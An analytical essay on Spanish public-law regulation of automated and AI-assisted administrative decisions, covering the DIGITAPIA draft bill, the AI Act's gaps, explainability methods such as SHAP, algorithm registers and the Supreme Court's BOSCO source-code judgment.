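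In the chapter from 2021 or 2022, Cerrillo i Martínez proposed that an authority may automate a discretionary decision if the system can decide at least as well as people would. He considered how complex and uncertain the situation was, how good the data were, and whether the decision required empathy, common sense or a weighing of interests. He concluded that where discretion was wide, AI should support officials without replacing them. He expected this conclusion to change as the technology developed, and noted that some algorithms, such as those in self-driving cars, could already make complex judgements.

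The 2026 textbook also rejects a single answer and appeals to the precautionary principle and to what the technology can do, but it drops the test of equal or better decisions. Cerrillo now writes that AI is more efficient than people where tasks are simple or data plentiful, but makes far more errors than public employees where uncertainty is high or the data are poor. The earlier chapter said only that technology should play a smaller part in such conditions. He thus makes a stronger claim about errors even though AI improved greatly in the meantime, and he cites no source for it.

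As a general statement about AI in 2026, the claim is unproven and probably too broad. It is plausible for some systems, since an official who notices a gap in the records can telephone the applicant and ask for the missing document. But officials also make mistakes when files are bad. A fair comparison would give officials and AI systems the same cases and judge the results independently, which is difficult when the law allows more than one outcome. The answer may also depend on the type of AI. A model that scores applications from a few fields of a form may fail on a poor file for reasons that do not affect a language model, which can read the whole file and point out a contradiction.

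Precaution means guarding against a serious risk before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. This principle supports Cerrillo's reservations about automating discretionary decisions. Under it, an authority should have to show that its system is good enough, so a lack of evidence counts against automation. One faulty system can also repeat its error across thousands of cases, which supports his position even if the system makes fewer mistakes per case than officials do.

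Delaying the use of AI can also cause harm. Huergo says that Spanish authorities are habitually late and chronically short of staff, and that this seriously harms the people who depend on them. A precautionary rule that compared AI only with a prompt and careful official would leave this out. The earlier test was better in this respect because it compared the system with the decisions that people could actually make.

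Spanish rules have mostly moved towards Ponce's position. The non-binding 2021 Charter of Digital Rights favours leaving discretionary decisions to people unless the law allows automation with adequate safeguards. Andalusia excluded value judgements from automated action in 2019, and the Balearic Islands did so in 2024. A 2025 Galician law generally limits AI to formal decisions that need no subjective assessment or legal interpretation.

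Castilla-La Mancha's law of the same year lets AI go further if a person validates the result. This falls short of the ban that Ponce recommended, since an official could approve the system's proposal without examining it. Cerrillo's textbook acknowledges that supervision depends on the responsible body's knowledge and resources, and a small council without specialists may do little more than approve what the system proposes.

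## A proposal for Spanish law and the BOSCO judgment, 2023 to 2026

While the regions were writing their own rules on automation, Cerrillo was preparing a bill for the whole of Spain. DIGITAPIA, the project he leads with Clara Velasco Rico, took shape in 2021 within a network of administrative lawyers who had been studying AI together since 2018. The Spanish state and the EU's recovery fund financed it. From April 2023 the team held six seminars, each on one problem, such as public procurement or the selection of staff. Officials presented systems they had worked on and discussed a possible rule with the team and people from industry and research centres. At a seventh seminar, the team combined the results into a single text.

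That text closes the project's book, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico's *La regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2025). The two editors wrote the first three chapters, on the same subjects as three working papers they published that year. Juli Ponce, who wants to reserve discretionary decisions for people, wrote the fourth. Other chapters cover automated inspections, impact assessments, procurement and the skills of public employees. The procurement chapter includes proposals to amend five articles of Spain's law on public contracts and add a new one.

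### The gap left by the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is mainly a law about products and sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. A public authority has duties as a "provider" if it develops a system, or as a "deployer" if it uses one under its own authority, much as a company would.

*El Reglamento de IA de la UE y competencias autonómicas*, which Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico wrote as the Act was being adopted in 2024, sets out some of these duties that are important to citizens. An authority that uses a high-risk system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database and assign competent people to oversee it. If a decision relies mainly on the system's output and seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role.

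But the Act does not determine which administrative decisions an authority may automate, what procedure it must follow first, or how people can appeal. A council could meet every duty in the Act and still not know whether Spanish law lets it refuse a grant automatically. Spain's own rules on AI did little to settle these questions. Under Law 15/2022 on equal treatment, the first Spanish statute to mention AI, authorities are to favour algorithms that minimise bias and are transparent, where technically feasible.

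Who should fill the gap is a constitutional question. The state sets the basic rules for all public authorities and the common administrative procedure, and the regions can add to them. Under the Constitutional Court's case law, state rules may be more detailed where they ensure citizens are treated equally, and must be less detailed where they concern an authority's internal organisation. AI affects both equal treatment and internal organisation. Cerrillo and Velasco accepted that automated decisions could justify fairly detailed state rules, but argued that whether to use AI at all is for each region or council to decide, as part of its power to organise itself.

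Cerrillo and Velasco also argued that the regions had a role in enforcing the Act. Regional bodies could supervise AI systems because the Act regulates AI as a product and many regions have powers over industrial safety. The government had designed its new supervisory agency, AESIA, around an early draft of the Act that provided for a single national supervisor, but the final version allows several. Cerrillo and Velasco suggested a network of state and regional authorities, perhaps coordinated by AESIA.

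In 2024 Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico left open whether Spain needed new safeguards or could rely on the Act and on each authority's own choices. In the first working paper, *Fundamentos normativos y competenciales de la propuesta normativa* (2025), they called for a statute. They argued that new rights and duties belonged in a statute because the existing rules on procedure are in statutes, though codes of ethics could fill in details. They ruled out an emergency decree because fast technical change does not by itself amount to the urgency that the constitution requires. The state would set rights, principles and basic criteria, and each authority could develop them.

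### Transparency and explainability

In the third working paper, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico distinguish algorithmic transparency from explainability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency means that information about a system's purpose, design, data and operation is available so that others can supervise it. Explainability is the capacity to give an affected person understandable reasons for a particular decision. They associate transparency mainly with regulators, developers and experts, who need technical documents, and explainability with citizens who want to appeal. For example, an auditor may have all the files on a system that decides applications for housing aid even though a rejected family does not know why it was refused.

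People can see directly how a simple model, such as a decision tree, reached a decision. For more complex models, the paper discusses two methods that produce an explanation after the decision.

LIME makes small changes to the data in one case and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to those results. The linear model is valid only for cases similar to that one, but it shows which facts most influenced the original model's output.

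SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a risk score of 20 and a particular applicant 80. Putting in only her income raises the score from 20 to 50, and putting in only her record of unpaid bills raises it to 30. Income therefore adds 30 points if it goes in first, and 50 if it goes in after the unpaid bills. SHAP assigns it the average, 40. The unpaid bills add 10 or 30, so SHAP assigns them 20. Together the two account for the whole 60-point difference.

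Such figures could help the applicant contest an error, such as a wrong income in her file, or support a discrimination claim if a factor that stands in for ethnicity had a large effect. Neither method requires the source code, but someone, usually the authority or its supplier, must be able to run the model.

Cerrillo and Velasco go further and write that SHAP's mathematical properties ensure an explanation that is neither biased nor arbitrary. This claim is too strong. SHAP divides credit fairly among the variables, but if the model discriminates, SHAP will only describe that discrimination accurately. Cerrillo and Velasco also cite a warning that these explanations are approximations and not a full legal justification. The results can be unstable when variables are closely correlated, as income and unpaid bills may well be. An authority that refuses an application must state the facts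 and the legal rule that led to the refusal, and a list of influential variables does not do that.

The paper wrongly places the AI Act's transparency duties for generative AI in article 52. In the final text, article 50 requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content, while article 53 requires technical documentation for general-purpose models. Article 52 sets out the procedure for classifying the most powerful of those models. The authors' 2024 study cited the correct articles.

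### The draft articles

The proposals would amend Laws 39/2015 and 40/2015, the two main statutes on administrative procedure and public bodies. The transparency proposals would make five main changes.

- People involved in a procedure would have a right to plain-language information about the AI systems used in automated action, including their scope and how they work.
- An automated decision would have to say that it was automated, state the consequences of this, and refer to the place on the authority's website that describes such actions.
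- Authorities would publish the parameters, rules and instructions behind each automated action, the data used to configure and train the system, the available appeals, and any impact assessments under the AI Act. A 2021 decree already requires part of this.
- Before approving automated action, an authority would have to settle the technical specifications, the training data and the arrangements for supervision and audit. It would also have to consider whether it could explain the resulting decisions.
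- Every AI system that an authority uses would go into a public register.

The notice requirement follows French law, but French law entitles individuals to more information. On request, a French authority must tell a person which data it processed, where the data came from, and how much weight each parameter had in that person's case. The Spanish draft requires authorities to design systems so that their actions can be explained, but the new individual right covers only the systems and how they work in general. Cerrillo and Velasco carefully distinguished explainability from transparency, but they did not give people a clear right to an explanation of decisions in their own cases. To get one, a rejected applicant would still have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons, data protection law or the AI Act.

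The criteria for deciding when to automate are in the second working paper, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico's *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada* (2025). Its new article 41 would cover systems that follow written rules as well as AI. Before starting one, an authority would have to give a reasoned assessment of:

- the degree of automation and its legal effects;
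- the impact on the general principles of administration and on people's rights;
- compliance with the national standards for security and for exchanging data between systems.

The draft does not exclude any type of decision, whereas German law allows full automation only where a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion. Cerrillo and Velasco put their reservations in the commentary. They add two objections to Cerrillo's earlier doubts about poor data, empathy and the weighing of interests: AI cannot interpret the law satisfactorily, and systems trained on past decisions may entrench old criteria.

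Their evidence on legal interpretation is weak. They cite a 2015 article on automated copyright notices, which doesn't show what a language model could do ten years later. Their concern about old criteria is stronger, because the problem comes from the data a system learns from and can persist however capable the system becomes.

Another clause covers fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. EU data protection law restricts these decisions, but a national statute can authorise them if it lays down suitable safeguards. The draft would authorise them in general, provided that authorities respect the rights in data protection law. This is close to circular, since data protection law leaves the safeguards to the statute.

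The last part of the draft article would let each authority set up a panel to hear complaints about automated actions. The panel would replace the usual internal appeal, and using it would be optional. It could be valuable for small claims that nobody would take to court, but a small council might find it hard to staff.

### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a database describing the algorithmic systems that public authorities use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to set one up, and a group of European cities has since drawn up a common format with up to 49 fields for each algorithm.

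Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024. It includes a template, guidance and a public collection of completed records, which explain what each tool does and why the department uses it. Scotland's register covers systems at every stage from first idea to retirement, but it contained only ten systems when Cerrillo and Velasco checked.

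Catalonia had made less progress. Barcelona's council announced a register in 2021 that was still not running four years later, and the regional government was developing its own. A Catalan observatory for AI in health had recorded 170 tools, but the public could see only summary figures.

The Spanish draft is broader than the British standard in that it would apply to every public authority, including the smallest councils, which could share a register. It would also cover AI that only advises officials, which the existing lists of automated actions leave out. However, its minimum contents omit the reason for using a system, which the British records include and which most readers would probably want to know first. The draft also sets no penalty for leaving a system out, although Cerrillo had argued since 2016 that duties to publish need enforcement. Barcelona's experience suggests that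 he was right about this.

### The BOSCO case

BOSCO is a program owned by Spain's ministry for the ecological transition. It checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, it determines whether an applicant meets the conditions to be classed as a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer.

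The foundation Civio, which investigates public authorities, found that the program was wrongly turning people away. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified were receiving the discount. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the software, a complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so these figures do not measure how many people BOSCO rejected by mistake.

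Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, and the case took seven years. Cerrillo and Velasco's account gets the sequence slightly wrong. It dates the first court ruling to 2022 and Civio's appeal to May 2024, after the appeal court had decided.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2019 | The national transparency council partly upholds Civio's complaint but does not order the release of the code |
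| 30 December 2021 | A central administrative court dismisses Civio's challenge |
| 30 April 2024 | The Audiencia Nacional, a higher court, dismisses its appeal |
| November 2024 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| 11 September 2025 | The Supreme Court rules for Civio |

The government first relied on intellectual property, but security later became the main obstacle to disclosing the code. In an order on the appeal, Spain's Supreme Court summarised the reasoning of the lower court, the Audiencia Nacional (Tribunal Supremo, 2024). The lower court had held that publishing code makes any weakness in a program more serious, especially if the program handles sensitive information. It had also held that keeping the code secret stops an attacker from studying it, and that authorities have no duty to develop all their software as open source.

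The argument has some force, since attackers do read published code. But it applies to practically every program that a public authority runs, so if it were enough by itself, authorities could refuse almost every request for source code. Secrecy also prevents people who would report weaknesses from finding them. In the Catalan exam case, the regional commission had answered a similar objection by saying that the authority should protect its computers.

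The national transparency council had changed its position by then. In May 2021, in a case about software for calculating pensions, it decided that the algorithm was public information. It added that until Spain had independent audits or a supervisory body offering equivalent guarantees, access to the code was the only effective check.

In judgment 1119/2025, the Tribunal Supremo (2025) ordered the government to give Civio the code. Civio (2025) reported that the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right and did not accept national security or intellectual property as absolute limits on it. Either interest may still justify a refusal in another case, but the authority will have to show what harm disclosure would do.

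The judgment answered a request from Civio, and other authorities may still wait for a request before disclosing their algorithms. Some jurists want to go further. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) contains an argument close to Andrés Boix's from 2020, and calls on authorities to publish their algorithms as they publish regulations, without waiting to be asked. Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* describes Civio's plans to file new requests citing the ruling and bring three test cases against authorities that resist.

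### What the draft would have given Civio

Cerrillo and Velasco wrote their proposals before the Supreme Court ruled and did not test them on BOSCO. Applying the articles to the case exposes some gaps.

The right to plain-language information would not have helped Civio, because it belongs to people involved in a procedure. A rejected household could try to use it but might also fail, because the right covers AI systems and BOSCO appears to check applicants against fixed conditions. The draft distinguishes systems "based on rules" from AI, and the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. For the same reason, BOSCO might not appear in the register.

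The duty to publish the rules behind automated actions would have been much more useful, since it applies whether or not a system uses AI. If the parameters and instructions had been online in 2018, Civio could have compared them with the legal conditions for the discount and perhaps found a mistake within days. Rejected households would have learned from their notices where to find them.

Even this depends on whether BOSCO's check counts as automated administrative action. Households apply to their electricity company, which consults the program, so the ministry could argue that no administrative procedure has taken place. A better draft would cover any program whose result decides whether someone receives a public benefit, regardless of who notifies the applicant.

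None of the proposed articles expressly requires an authority to release source code. One would require authorities to guarantee access to information about their AI systems, but the proposals do not change the limits in transparency law, so the ministry could still have refused Civio the source code for the same reasons. Like the Catalan teacher before the second ruling in the exam case, Civio would then have had a description of the rules but no way to check that the program followed them.

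The publication proposed in the draft could have given thousands of households useful information at once, without a lawsuit. The judgment instead allows an organisation to check whether the published description is true, if it has programmers, lawyers and seven years to pursue a case.

### The position in late 2026

The Spanish parliament does not appear to have adopted any of the draft articles. Several regions have passed laws that mention AI, and Galicia's law of April 2025 covers it most fully, but Cerrillo and Velasco think these laws generally do not address the risks completely.

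The 2 August 2030 deadline that their first working paper gives for public authorities applies only to high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply. New systems follow the general timetable. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses, including decisions on essential public benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, but it is unconfirmed whether the later date is now law.

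The government's guide of November 2026 reserves the final decision for a person, whereas draft article 41 of the DIGITAPIA bill would allow AI to take some decisions alone. The guide does not change article 41 of the current statute, which still permits automated action.

Cerrillo's 2026 textbook treats the supervisor's knowledge and resources as important because leaving the decision to a person protects people only if that person can disagree with the system. An official who has two hundred files to sign by Friday and doesn't know how the program ranks them is unlikely to overrule it. The AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but only for high-risk systems.

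Cerrillo similarly argues that courts need expertise to review decisions that rely on algorithms. In the BOSCO case, for example, the Audiencia Nacional had to judge whether hiding the code made the program more secure. Computer security specialists disagree on that question, and legal training is little help in answering it.
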